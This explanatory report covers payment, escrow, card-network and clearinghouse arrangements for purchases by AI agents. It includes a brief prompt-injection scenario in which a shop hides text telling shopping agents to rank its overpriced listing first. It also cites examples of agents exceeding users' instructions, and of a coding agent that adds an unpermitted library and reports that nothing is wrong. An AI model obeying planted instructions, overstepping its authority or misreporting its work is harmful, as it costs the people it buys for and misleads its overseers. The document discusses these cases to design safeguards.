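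Human arbitration is too expensive for most small jobs. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI Arbitrator that reads the documents in construction disputes and drafts a decision for review (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). Humans still make the final decision (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). US arbitration law is unsettled on how much of the process can be automated.

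A sensible arrangement would combine these approaches, using proofs for whatever software can verify, letting either side challenge the result, and reserving human arbitrators for disputes large enough to justify their fees.

### Refunds and late delivery

When an agent pays for a web request through x402, the payment is immediate and final. This suits a data request that costs a few cents, but not a flight that the buyer may cancel.

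*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes handling such purchases through hold-and-capture escrow, which works like a hotel's hold on a guest's card. The buyer's money goes into escrow, and the seller receives it ("captures" it) only after confirming delivery. If the seller cannot deliver, the money goes back to the buyer. If nobody acts before the hold expires, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's permission. The card companies' version also lets cardholders dispute a payment later through a chargeback. The proposal is based on a blockchain version of this escrow that Coinbase and Shopify built in 2025.

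The seller's reservation has its own deadline. Suppose an airline holds a seat until 18:00. If the hold on the money ended at 17:00, the airline could issue a ticket at 17:30 and find that the buyer had taken the money back. The proposal therefore sets the deadlines in a fixed order. The airline might have to issue the ticket by 17:54, while the hold on the money lasts until 17:59, which leaves five minutes for the payment to go through. If the escrow's operator is still too slow, it has to pay the airline.

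After capture, the seller's own cancellation rules determine the refund. The money comes first from the seller's account, then from reserves and delayed payments the operator has withheld, and finally from the operator's own pool. To protect this pool, the operator limits each seller's refundable business and counts every offer as soon as the seller makes it. Otherwise, a seller using $90,000 of a $100,000 limit could make a hundred $1,000 offers at once and end up with $190,000 in refundable business.

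All three authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version. They have published a design but no measurements.

### The cost of locked money

Escrow ties up the buyer's fee and often the seller's deposit. If capital costs 10% a year, locking up 100 for 30 days costs only 0.82. The larger obstacle is having enough cash. A provider that completes 1,000 jobs a day, with a deposit of 100 on each and a three-day challenge period, must keep 300,000 locked up at all times, even if each job takes only a minute.

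This favors large, established providers. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, the operator would hold back part of sellers' income for a set time, with stricter terms for new sellers and those with many cancellations. This protects buyers but makes it harder for newcomers to start. Shorter challenge periods would release the money sooner but give buyers less time to find defects.

### Who may hold the money

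A company usually needs permission to hold or move other people's money. Mao and colleagues cite US rules that require money transmitters to register and report suspicious transactions, and the EU's licensing rules for crypto services. They read international anti-money-laundering guidance as placing these duties on the company that runs the platform, not on each agent. The company would then have to verify who deployed each agent, which would also help a cheated client find someone to sue.

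Using a smart contract does not clearly avoid these rules. In hold-and-capture escrow, the operator cannot send the money to an arbitrary address, but it decides when the seller gets paid. Mohammadkhani and colleagues also offer a faster option that pays trusted sellers immediately and keeps a reserve for refunds. They acknowledge that the operator has custody of that reserve. An ARS underwriter may also need a separate license, because it sells something very close to insurance, which usually requires one.

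Before paying, a firm should find out who can move the money and what happens to it if the holder goes bankrupt. If the holder has mixed the money with its own funds, the firm may have to wait for repayment alongside other creditors.

### Which jobs can be judged

Escrow works best when both sides can agree in advance on a test that is cheap to run and hard to fool.

| Job | What an evaluator can check | What it may miss |
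|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Bank receipt, amount and minimum rate | Little, if the agreement sets the rate |
| Software | Whether the code passes agreed tests | Flaws that the tests do not cover |
| Server delivery | Carrier's record and number of machines | Used or defective parts |
| Market study | Deadline, length and sources | Whether the conclusions are right |
| Logo | File format and size | Whether the client likes it |

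Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design would verify most shipped orders and travel bookings using a signed record from the operator's software. The record proves only that the software reported a delivery, not that the parcel arrived, so buyers get a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge it. For subjective work, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter decides.

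Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a job until someone can verify each part. For the market study, a program could check that every source exists and that every figure matches its source. These checks would catch invented data, but a study with correct figures can still recommend the wrong market.

Some failures also appear long after the vault has released payment. A tax return that looks complete can bring a penalty a year later, and a software flaw may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Other harms, such as a leak of private data, have no agreed price on which an underwriter could base coverage. For such work, A is better off choosing a provider it can identify and sue, and paying in stages to limit its loss if the first part is bad.

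## Card networks as rule-makers for purchases by agents

A shop can sell to a stranger without escrow if the stranger pays by card. Visa and Mastercard bind the buyer's bank and the seller's bank to common rules, including rules for reversing a payment. Since 2025 both networks have been extending those rules to purchases by AI agents.

### How a card payment works

Suppose firm A buys a $400 network switch from an online shop with its company card. The shop sends the card details to its bank. The card network passes the request to the bank that issued A's card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The issuing bank later pays the shop's bank, and A pays its card bill at the end of the month.

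The shop does not need to know whether A can pay. Once A's bank has approved the purchase, the network's rules oblige it to pay, even if A goes bankrupt the next day. A has protection too, in the form of a chargeback, which reverses a disputed payment:

1. The switch never arrives, and A complains to its bank.
2. A's bank takes the $400 back from the shop's bank through the network, and the shop's bank takes it from the shop.
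3. The shop can contest this with evidence, such as the carrier's delivery record.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

If the shop has closed in the meantime, its bank loses the $400. The bank therefore has good reason to vet shops before it lets them accept cards.

Unlike escrow, this arrangement needs an evaluator only for the few purchases that someone disputes. Its weakness is that a buyer can receive the switch, falsely deny having ordered it, and get the money back unless the shop has good evidence. The denial is more believable when an agent placed the order, because the buyer can blame the software.

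### One purchase by an agent

Mastercard announced its scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Visa followed in October with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops recognize agents. The two differ in detail, but if A's agent bought the switch, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Registration: the agent's developer applies to the network, which vets the agent and lists its public key.
2. Token: A adds its card once, and A's bank confirms that the card belongs to A. The network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number tied to this agent and to limits that A sets, such as $500 per purchase.
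3. Signed request: the agent signs its request to the shop, much as in Web Bot Auth, and the shop checks the signature against the listed key. Under Visa's protocol, the signature also covers whether the agent is browsing or paying.
4. Payment: the agent submits the token. The request takes the usual route through both banks, with a marker that an agent is buying, so A's bank can apply stricter checks.

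A stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number, since A's bank can cancel the token without replacing the card. Registration also assures the shop that the network has vetted the agent and can expel it, which a verified name under ANS does not.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, keeps a person involved in every purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what the user authorized. The network then supplies a token with its own card number, security code and expiration date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

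In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks shops to make sure that their websites do not accidentally block agents and that their fraud systems recognize agents' legitimate purchases. Many fraud systems treat automated visits as a warning sign.

### What AP2 mandates prove

A token limits how much an agent can spend but contains little about what the buyer wanted. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds three kinds of signed mandates. AP2 works with cards and other means of payment.

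| Mandate | Who signs | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The buyer | What the agent may buy later, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date |
| Cart | The shop, then the buyer | The exact items, price and delivery terms |
| Payment | The buyer | The amount, the means of payment, and whether the buyer was present |

If A's purchasing manager is present, the shop signs a cart with one switch for $400, which commits the shop to that price. The manager checks the cart on a phone and signs it too. To let the agent buy overnight, the manager signs an intent mandate beforehand that allows, for example, the purchase of one 24-port switch under $500 by Friday. The agent then looks for an offer that fits. A shop unsure whether its offer matches the mandate can ask the manager to confirm.

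If A later denies the order, A's bank can use the mandates to show that someone with A's key approved these terms, that the shop offered them, and that nobody changed the price afterward. The bank can also see whether a person approved the final cart or only the general instruction.

The signatures cannot show whether the agent understood the instruction. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, adds that they cannot prove the agent acted in the user's interest or free of outside incentives. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, wants mandates to also record priorities and trade-offs, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." A shop's software can check that condition, but a wish for a hotel "near the beach" is harder to check unless the mandate sets a distance.

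### What is in use

The first agent purchase on Mastercard's network was made in the third quarter of 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025). Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders were the first to get access. Mastercard planned to include its other US banks that November and to expand worldwide in early 2026. In March 2026, Mastercard announced live purchases in Latin America and the Caribbean with 17 banks and processors, including Santander and Bancolombia. Agents bought cosmetics, groceries, books and digital goods. All of these purchases took place in controlled environments, although the announcement describes agent payments as working "at scale".

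Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. AP2 was at an earlier stage, and Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of it in early 2026.

| Scheme | Where | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | United States, then worldwide in stages | US cardholders eligible since late 2025, controlled purchases in Latin America |
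| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and its partners | Hundreds of agent purchases across Visa's program by December 2025 |
| ChatGPT Wallet | United States | Subscribers to the Pro plan, since November 2026 |
| AP2 | Open specification | Little adoption in early 2026 |

These figures mostly count who could use a scheme. They give little information about how many purchases agents make, and none about how often those purchases are disputed.

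### The limit that changed during the negotiation

Mandates can also go out of date. In the hypothetical server purchase from Reid and colleagues, the buyer (firm A) cuts its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent does not recheck its limit and closes the deal at, say, $16,000.

| Check | Would it have stopped the deal? |
|---|---|
| A's agent reads the limit again just before accepting | Yes |
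| A person at A confirms the final terms | Yes, if that person notices the amount |
| B verifies the signature on A's mandate | No, because the mandate for $20,000 is genuine |
| B asks whether A has revoked the mandate | Yes, if A published the revocation |
| A's bank checks the limit on the payment token | It stops the payment, but A may still be bound by the contract |
| Both sides have a cooling-off period | No, but A could cancel afterward |

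The simplest fix would have been for A's agent to check the limit again. But B cannot verify that A's agent does this, so B needs a mandate it can check for itself. If A's mandates expired after 24 hours, the agent would have had to request a new one before closing, and the new one would have allowed only $10,000. A marketplace could also require both agents to send their principals a structured summary of the terms before the deal becomes binding, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

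The bank's check comes after the agents have agreed. By then, B may have set the servers aside or ordered parts, and it could claim damages if A's card is declined. The limit therefore has to be checked before acceptance, and the payment token is a second safeguard.

Under present rules, A would probably bear the loss. A firm is often bound by what an employee agrees to if the employee appeared to have authority, even if the firm had privately reduced that authority. Courts may treat AI agents the same way, since most US states already recognize contracts made by software without human review. A chargeback is unlikely to help if B ships exactly what A's agent ordered, and much of the law that protects cardholders covers only consumers. Reid and colleagues see the marketplace's dispute process as the practical route.

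A would have a much stronger case if it had published the revocation and B had not looked. If the developer of A's agent built in the single check, A might also have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract. Either way, A still has the servers, so its loss is whatever it overspent on machines it does not need.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Wagman gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorized, and every company supplied what the agent ordered.

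US card rules deal well with older problems and poorly with this one.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss on a consumer's credit card |
|---|---|
| A stranger used the card | The bank or the shop, with the cardholder liable for at most $50 by law |
| The goods never arrived | The shop |
| The shop sent something other than the agent ordered | The shop |
| The agent ordered the wrong thing and the shop sent it | Unsettled, but the cardholder has already paid |

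Debit cards give less legal protection. The federal law on electronic transfers covers errors and unauthorized payments, but not disputes about the quality of goods, so debit cardholders rely on the network's own rules for those. The law also generally treats a payment as authorized if the customer gave whoever made it access to the account and had not yet told the bank to stop allowing that party's payments. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that misreads its instructions.

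At the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, banks and lawyers debated who should pay when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. An agent may also get access to more of a bank account than a purchase requires. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

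Some banks have made customers responsible for what their AI agents do. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi changed its terms in November to treat anything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked. JPMorgan Chase and PNC had revised their terms earlier. According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the banks are telling customers that they bear the risk of an agent's mistakes as well as hacks. Courts may not fully enforce Citi's clause, because US law does not let a bank use its terms to remove a consumer's rights over unauthorized transfers, and the customer did not give access to a hacker who takes over the agent.

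Wagman suggests asking which party could prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose an agent misbooks one trip in 200 and the average mistake costs $600, so mistakes cost an average of $3 per trip. If the provider could prevent most of them by adding a confirmation step that costs 20 cents per trip, it should, but it has little reason to if users bear the $3. Unlike a single user, the provider can also see where its model goes wrong across thousands of trips.

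Under the same test, the loss may fall on the user or the shop instead. A user who writes "book something nice" could avoid many disputes by giving a date, and a shop whose agent slips worse terms into a counteroffer is best placed to stop this. A fair default would make the provider pay when the agent violates a clear, recorded instruction, the user pay when the instruction allowed the purchase, and the shop pay when it misled the agent. Mandates would supply the evidence needed to apply this rule, and providers could insure against their share of the losses.

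Card networks have moved liability this way before. From October 2015, as US banks introduced chip cards, the networks made whichever side had not adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had dropped 87% at shops that had upgraded. Thieves turned to online purchases, where the chip gave no protection.

A rule for agents will be harder to agree on. As Wagman notes, AI developers, payment companies and shopping platforms all gain from a common message format, but each would rather have someone else pay for mistakes. AI providers were also not members of the card networks when the existing rules were developed, so a network has to apply its rules to them through its terms for registering agents.

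### Manipulation within a valid mandate

An attacker can influence how an agent uses a mandate without forging one, so every signature on the resulting purchase can be genuine. In published security tests, shopping agents have chosen the attacker's product after researchers hid instructions or persuasive text in product pages and offers.

Suppose the buyer has signed an intent mandate for running shoes under $150. A fraudulent shop lists a pair worth $20 for $149, with hidden text instructing agents to rank the listing first. The shop signs the cart, the price is below the limit and the shoes arrive. The buyer has overpaid by $129 and may have no grounds for a chargeback if the listing described the shoes accurately.

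The limit at least caps the loss at $149 per purchase. A buyer can reduce the risk further by naming a brand or a list of approved shops, although the agent then has fewer offers to compare. Approving the final cart in person helps only if the buyer checks it carefully, and someone who approves ten purchases a day may stop checking. The network sees purchases by many agents, so if many of them suddenly buy overpriced shoes from a new shop, it can warn banks or suspend the shop, which neither the buyer nor the agent's developer could do alone.

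### Fees, admission and liability

The networks' position also gives them a great deal of power over agents, because they decide which agents to register, what each payment costs and which side wins a dispute. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the networks now compete for control of authentication and authorization rules as well as for payment volume. A developer whose agent isn't registered could lose access to a large share of online shops.

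In the US, a shop typically pays 2–3% of the sale price when a customer uses a credit card. Most of this goes to the cardholder's bank as an interchange fee, which the card network sets. The EU caps this fee at 0.3% for consumer credit cards and 0.2% for debit cards. In November 2025, Visa and Mastercard offered to lower US credit card interchange fees by 0.1 percentage points (10 cents on a $100 purchase) for five years to settle a lawsuit that merchants had begun in 2005.

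Mastercard's payment network revenue rose 11% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of higher prices, according to Morningstar's *Mastercard 3Q Profit Rises on Payment Network, Services Growth* (2026). The company as a whole earned $4.63 billion on revenue of $9.81 billion, or 47 cents on each dollar. Profits this high suggest that shops have had little success in bargaining prices down, though they do not prove abuse.

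Tokens can help a card network keep payments away from its rivals. US law requires every debit card to work with at least two unaffiliated networks, so that shops can choose the cheaper one. But when a customer pays with a token, the rival network needs the real account number to process the payment. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, accused Mastercard of forcing shops to use its network for certain online payments by refusing to supply that number. Mastercard settled and agreed to provide it. Agent payments rely on tokens throughout, so the same duty to supply account numbers should apply to them from the start.

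### The case against Visa

The US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it monopolizes debit payments. According to the complaint, more than 60% of US debit transactions run on Visa's network and bring it over $7 billion a year in fees. The complaint also alleges that Visa penalizes shops and banks that send too many payments through cheaper networks, and that it paid technology companies that might have become competitors to work with it instead.

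Visa called the lawsuit meritless and said it faces growing competition. In June 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The allegations matter for agents because an agent could easily compare the cost of every available means of payment. An exclusive deal between a network and a large AI provider could prevent that comparison before shops or buyers notice.

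The networks defend their role by pointing to fraud control and consumer protection. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026) reports that Mastercard expects purchases by agents to increase demand for fraud protection and dispute resolution. Mastercard also wants agents to use a tokenized version of the card the consumer chose, which preserves the consumer's rewards and preferences, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

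Much of this defense is sound. A network that processes billions of payments can detect fraud that a single bank would miss, and buyers are more willing to try an unknown shop if they can reverse the payment. These benefits justify common rules and vetting, but not penalties for using another network. The rule about the consumer's chosen card also benefits Mastercard, because an agent that must respect that choice cannot switch to a cheaper payment method on its own. A user should be able to permit the switch in the mandate.

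### Rivals to the card networks

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their own standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. It is unrelated to the similarly named escrow system from Virtuals. The protocol let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT, using a token limited to one shop and amount. Wagman reports that OpenAI shelved this checkout in early 2026. OpenAI later returned with ChatGPT Wallet, as a partner of the card networks. It takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that a platform paid by shops would have a conflict of interest that its users cannot see.

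Direct bank transfers avoid interchange fees, and instant transfers are generally final, which sellers like but which leaves buyers without chargebacks. Large US banks let outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Bank of America is working out who would be liable for such payments and wants a person to approve money leaving an account, reports Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Banks have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest (Albu, 2026), so they have a commercial reason to restrict agents as well as a genuine security concern.

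Stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, suit very small payments. If a card payment costs 2% plus 10 cents, the fee on a $100 purchase is $2.10, but the fee on a 5-cent data request is just over 10 cents, twice the price of the request. Agents can pay such small amounts in stablecoins through x402 or through the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, which Mao and colleagues rated the most mature of the agent payment systems they reviewed. With this protocol, an agent can put money into escrow once, sign vouchers as it uses a service and settle later, so it does not need a separate blockchain payment for each request.

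Mastercard also entered this market in June 2026, when it launched Agent Pay for Machines for rapid, small payments between agents (Mastercard, 2026). More than 30 companies support it, including Stripe, Tempo and Coinbase, the company behind x402. Stablecoins may therefore put less pressure on the networks' fees than their low costs would suggest.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, instead wants open standards that no payment company owns. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), FIDO's head, Andrew Shikiar, calls for a verifiable identity for every agent, clear limits on each transaction and authority that a person can withdraw at any time. Shikiar counts AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a similar framework from Mastercard, as contributions to this effort. With a common format, a shop could check the same mandate whether the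 buyer pays by card, bank transfer or stablecoin, and an agent's developer could change networks without rebuilding its software. The card networks would still have an advantage in disputes, because a standard for mandates does not give anyone the power to take money back from a shop.

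## Central clearing in finance and the proposal for an agent clearinghouse

A card network handles each purchase as a separate payment. Firms that trade with each other all day can settle with far fewer payments if a clearinghouse first offsets what they owe one another. In many financial markets the clearinghouse also guarantees the trades. Several proposals use the term "agent clearinghouse", but most of them use it for something other than offsetting debts or guaranteeing trades.

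### Netting with three firms

Suppose firm A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80.

| Firm | Owes | Is owed | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 |
| B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 |

If each firm paid its debt separately, 270 would change hands. A clearinghouse can settle all three debts by collecting 20 from A and paying 10 each to B and C. The firms could not have done this in pairs, because no two of them owe each other money.

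Netting also limits the damage from a bankruptcy. If A fails before anyone has paid, B could lose 100 and still owe C 90. After netting, A's failure leaves only 20 unpaid, provided the courts uphold the netting.

Derivatives traders sometimes net without a guarantor by cancelling redundant contracts, a practice known as trade compression. *TradeMech* (2026), which proposes another netting method, notes that compression can leave a firm with a different debtor, so the firms affected have to agree. Central clearing avoids this problem and achieves the most netting, but the clearinghouse takes on the risk that a trader fails.

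### How a central counterparty guarantees a trade

Suppose B agrees to sell A 10 tonnes of nickel in three months at $30,000 a tonne. A clearinghouse, or central counterparty, replaces this contract with two, buying the nickel from B and selling it to A. As long as A and B both meet their obligations, the two contracts cancel out. If the price rises to $35,000 and B defaults, the clearinghouse has to buy the nickel at the new price and deliver it to A at the old one, losing $50,000.

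A clearinghouse protects itself by collecting margin, which is money or other collateral. Initial margin, which each side pays when it enters the trade, covers price moves that may occur before the clearinghouse can replace a failed member's contracts. Variation margin covers moves that have already happened. Under the rules described in the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), nickel traders usually have one hour to meet a margin call during the day. UK law, like the EU law it came from, requires margin to cover the losses from at least 99% of movements in the clearinghouse's exposure over a suitable period.

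### Who pays when margin runs out

Members also pay into a default fund, which covers losses that exceed a failed member's margin. In the example below, a member's default costs the clearinghouse 80.

| Source of money, in order | Pays | Loss remaining | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin | 50 | 30 | Traders who take more risk pay more |
| The defaulter's share of the default fund | 10 | 20 | Members have more of their own money at stake |
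| The clearinghouse's own money | 5 | 15 | The operator loses if it sets margin too low |
| The surviving members' shares | 15 | 0 | Members want strict admission and help to limit losses |

Margin of 70 instead of 50 would have covered the defaulter's entire loss. But high margin drives customers away, and a clearinghouse that earns fees on each trade may prefer to keep margin low. In this example, the clearinghouse bears only 5 of the 20 that the defaulter cannot cover. Surviving members bear the other 15, so they have good reason to demand a say in the margin rules. A larger contribution from the clearinghouse would give it more reason to be careful.

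An underwriter of a single job under the Agentic Risk Standard relies on premiums and collateral to cover its losses. A central counterparty can also draw on funds from members who had no part in the failed trade.

### Lehman Brothers in 2008

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet (now LCH) had to take over the bank's interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports 66,390 trades in five major currencies. The $9 trillion in the title is the amount on which the parties calculated interest, but the sum at risk was far smaller.

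LCH declared Lehman in default at 09:15 on September 15. By 09:40, six traders from member banks were hedging the portfolio with trades whose gains would offset further losses. LCH auctioned the hedged swaps to its members between September 24 and October 3. Surviving members lost nothing from the default. Closing out the swaps used 35% of Lehman's initial margin, according to a presentation by SwapClear, LCH's swap service. LCH returned roughly the other two thirds to Lehman's administrator, according to an interview in Energy Risk (2010).

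The margin was large enough, but LCH also needed help from its members. Banks had promised when they joined SwapClear that if a member defaulted, they would send staff to help, bid in the auctions and take on the failed member's trades.

The rest of Lehman's business was harder to unwind, as de Terán (2008) reported in *Financial News*. Lehman had mixed some customers' futures positions with its own, and LCH at first received coded printouts instead of usable digital records. Sorting out which positions belonged to whom took about 36 hours while prices were swinging sharply. LCH could wait because it held spare margin from Lehman's trades in other markets. An agent clearinghouse would face the same problem if it could not tell which principal each trade belonged to.

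### Nasdaq Clearing in 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was a member of Nasdaq Clearing in his own name. He had bet heavily on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices, and on September 10, 2018, the gap widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), and the margin model covered moves of up to about €4. Aas could not meet a margin call, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

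To avoid moving prices further, Nasdaq sold Einar Aas's positions in a closed auction and invited only four of the market's 166 members. Critics replied that having so few bidders could have let them buy at a deep discount, according to *The aftershocks of Einar Aas*.

FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports that Nasdaq paid €7 million of the remaining €114 million loss and the default fund paid €107 million, or 94%. Members received notices on a Thursday to refill the fund by the following Monday. Nasdaq then raised margins to shift risk from the shared fund back to the owner of each portfolio. It also temporarily put in about €19 million of its own money, to be used before the shared fund in the next loss. Both changes would have reduced what other members paid if Nasdaq had made them earlier.

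Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, found that Nasdaq Clearing had required too little financial and operational capacity from its members and that a calculation error had led to insufficient margin calls (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). But it said it had not established that the error caused the 2018 losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021). It fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million Swedish kronor, which an appeals court cut to 250 million (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*).

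LCH's members contributed staff and bids but no money, while Nasdaq's members paid for losses on a trade they had not made, backed by margin they had not set. An agent clearinghouse that guaranteed trades would expose its members to the same risk, so a firm should find out its maximum liability before joining.

### The cancelled nickel trades of 2022

On March 7, 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose from just under $30,000 to about $48,000 a tonne. By 06:08 the next morning it had passed $101,000. Traders with short positions, who had promised to deliver nickel, were rushing to buy it back, and others who knew this drove the price up. Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel, had built up one of the largest of these positions in private deals outside the exchange.

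The exchange's clearinghouse, LME Clear, calculated that it would have to demand $19.75 billion in extra margin. It expected at least five members to default, and the LME's chief executive thought at least four more might follow. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close out their positions, driving the price up further and causing more defaults. LME Clear's chief executive called this a "death spiral". Margin calls protect the clearinghouse, but they take cash from members when those members can least spare it.

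The managers considered four options:

| Option | Why they rejected or chose it |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and set margin by their prices | Risked a chain of defaults |
| Keep the trades and set margin by the previous day's price | LME Clear would hold too little collateral |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Would impose deals that nobody had agreed to |
| Cancel every trade since midnight | Chosen, although sellers would lose their profits |

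The LME stopped nickel trading at 08:15 and announced the cancellation shortly after noon. Tobin and Onstad report in *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* that the exchange cancelled $12 billion in trades. The hedge fund Elliott sued, saying it had lost about $456 million in profits. It argued that the exchange should have chosen the second option, which required only $570 million in extra margin.

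The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023. It found that the exchange had acted for the market as a whole, and that it did not have to consult the traders first because it had to decide quickly. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

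The cancellation was lawful, but the LME had let the crisis grow. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, fined it £9.2 million in March 2025. Only fairly junior staff were on duty overnight, and nobody had trained them to recognize this kind of disorder. As prices soared, they switched off the automatic price limits instead of alerting senior managers.

Cancelling the trades may have kept the clearinghouse from collapsing, but it also shifted the cost from members facing margin calls to traders who had sold at high prices. UK law makes such decisions hard to challenge, since the exchange generally owes no damages unless it acted in bad faith or violated human rights. An agent clearinghouse would need a similar power for emergencies. Its rules should limit when the operator may use that power and provide for independent review, especially if the operator's own money is at risk.

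### What the agent proposals ask for

Chiu (2025), in *Trust at Machine Speed*, begins with London in the 1770s, when clerks who had carried cheques from bank to bank started meeting in a tavern to exchange them. Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* gives a similar account of 31 banks in 1832. It calls their institution the London Clearing House, or LCH, but the LCH that handled Lehman's swaps grew out of a separate clearinghouse for commodity trades. The bankers' clearinghouse exchanged and netted cheques but did not guarantee them. LCH's success in 2008 is therefore no evidence for the kind of institution either text describes.

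Chiu proposes an independent body that would verify each agent's identity and its principal's authority and resources, monitor the negotiation, check that both sides perform, and handle disputes. Monitoring is meant to catch misread terms. In Chiu's example, a laboratory's agent orders 500 units of a chemical at $12 each. The supplier's agent confirms the order but has matched it to a product of a different purity, and both agents' logs show agreement until the wrong chemical arrives. Chiu acknowledges that nobody can yet measure such a mismatch as it develops, or monitor a negotiation properly without seeing the firms' secrets.

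Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, calls for identities and reputations that follow an agent from deal to deal, a human accountable for each agent, and rules on when an agent must stop and ask. It notes that reputation would give established organizations an advantage over newcomers, which would benefit many of its customers.

The most detailed proposal is RAILS, a protocol from the company Evolutionairy AI. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) uses "clearing" to mean deciding whether an agent did what it promised, who was at fault and what should happen to the money. The parties first sign acceptance criteria and agree on the minimum strength of evidence required for payment. Several verifiers, which can be programs, AI models or people, then give verdicts and state what evidence they relied on. The protocol ignores any verdict that relies on evidence below the agreed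 minimum.

In one worked example, a coding agent is due to earn $1,500 for fixing a payment bug. It fixes the bug but adds an outside software library without the permission its contract requires. An AI judge accepts the agent's report that nothing is wrong, and a human reviewer also misses the library. A simple program that compares the code with the contract catches it. RAILS discards the AI judge's verdict because it relied on the agent's report, releases $1,300 and keeps $200 for the cost of removing the library. This safeguard depends on honest verifiers, because the AI judge's verdict would have counted if it had concealed its use of the agent's report.

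In a second case, a shopping agent buys a 65-watt laptop charger for a user who needs 100 watts, and chargebacks don't cover this kind of mistake. RAILS would find the agent at fault and instruct the network to hold or reverse the payment. But a reversal would put the loss on the shop, which did nothing wrong, rather than on the agent's provider.

| Function | Chiu | Salesforce | RAILS | Central counterparty |
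|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes who is dealing | Yes | Yes | Uses other systems' credentials | Yes, through membership |
| Monitors the negotiation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judges whether the work meets the contract | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely needs to |
| Nets debts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guarantees trades with a shared fund | No | No | No | Yes |

RAILS comes closest to the last row, since it would set how much collateral an agent must post and when the agent forfeits it. But de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave the size of any default fund, members' contributions and the order of losses to other institutions. RAILS therefore resembles the evaluator in an escrow system more than it does LCH.

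### Why most agent work is hard to clear

A central counterparty must be able to replace whatever a failed member owed. LCH could auction Lehman's swaps because other banks traded the same kind of contract and could price them within hours. There is no such market for half-finished market studies. If B's agent failed halfway through a study for A, the clearinghouse would have to hire another agent to start again, and A might dispute whether the new study is as good.

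Setting margin also requires a history of prices. Nasdaq had seven years of data on its electricity spread and still set margin too low for the worst day. An agent's record may be only months old, and it becomes a less reliable guide to future performance if the agent's owner changes the model. Even in finance, customers often want terms that do not fit a standard contract, according to the interview in Energy Risk.

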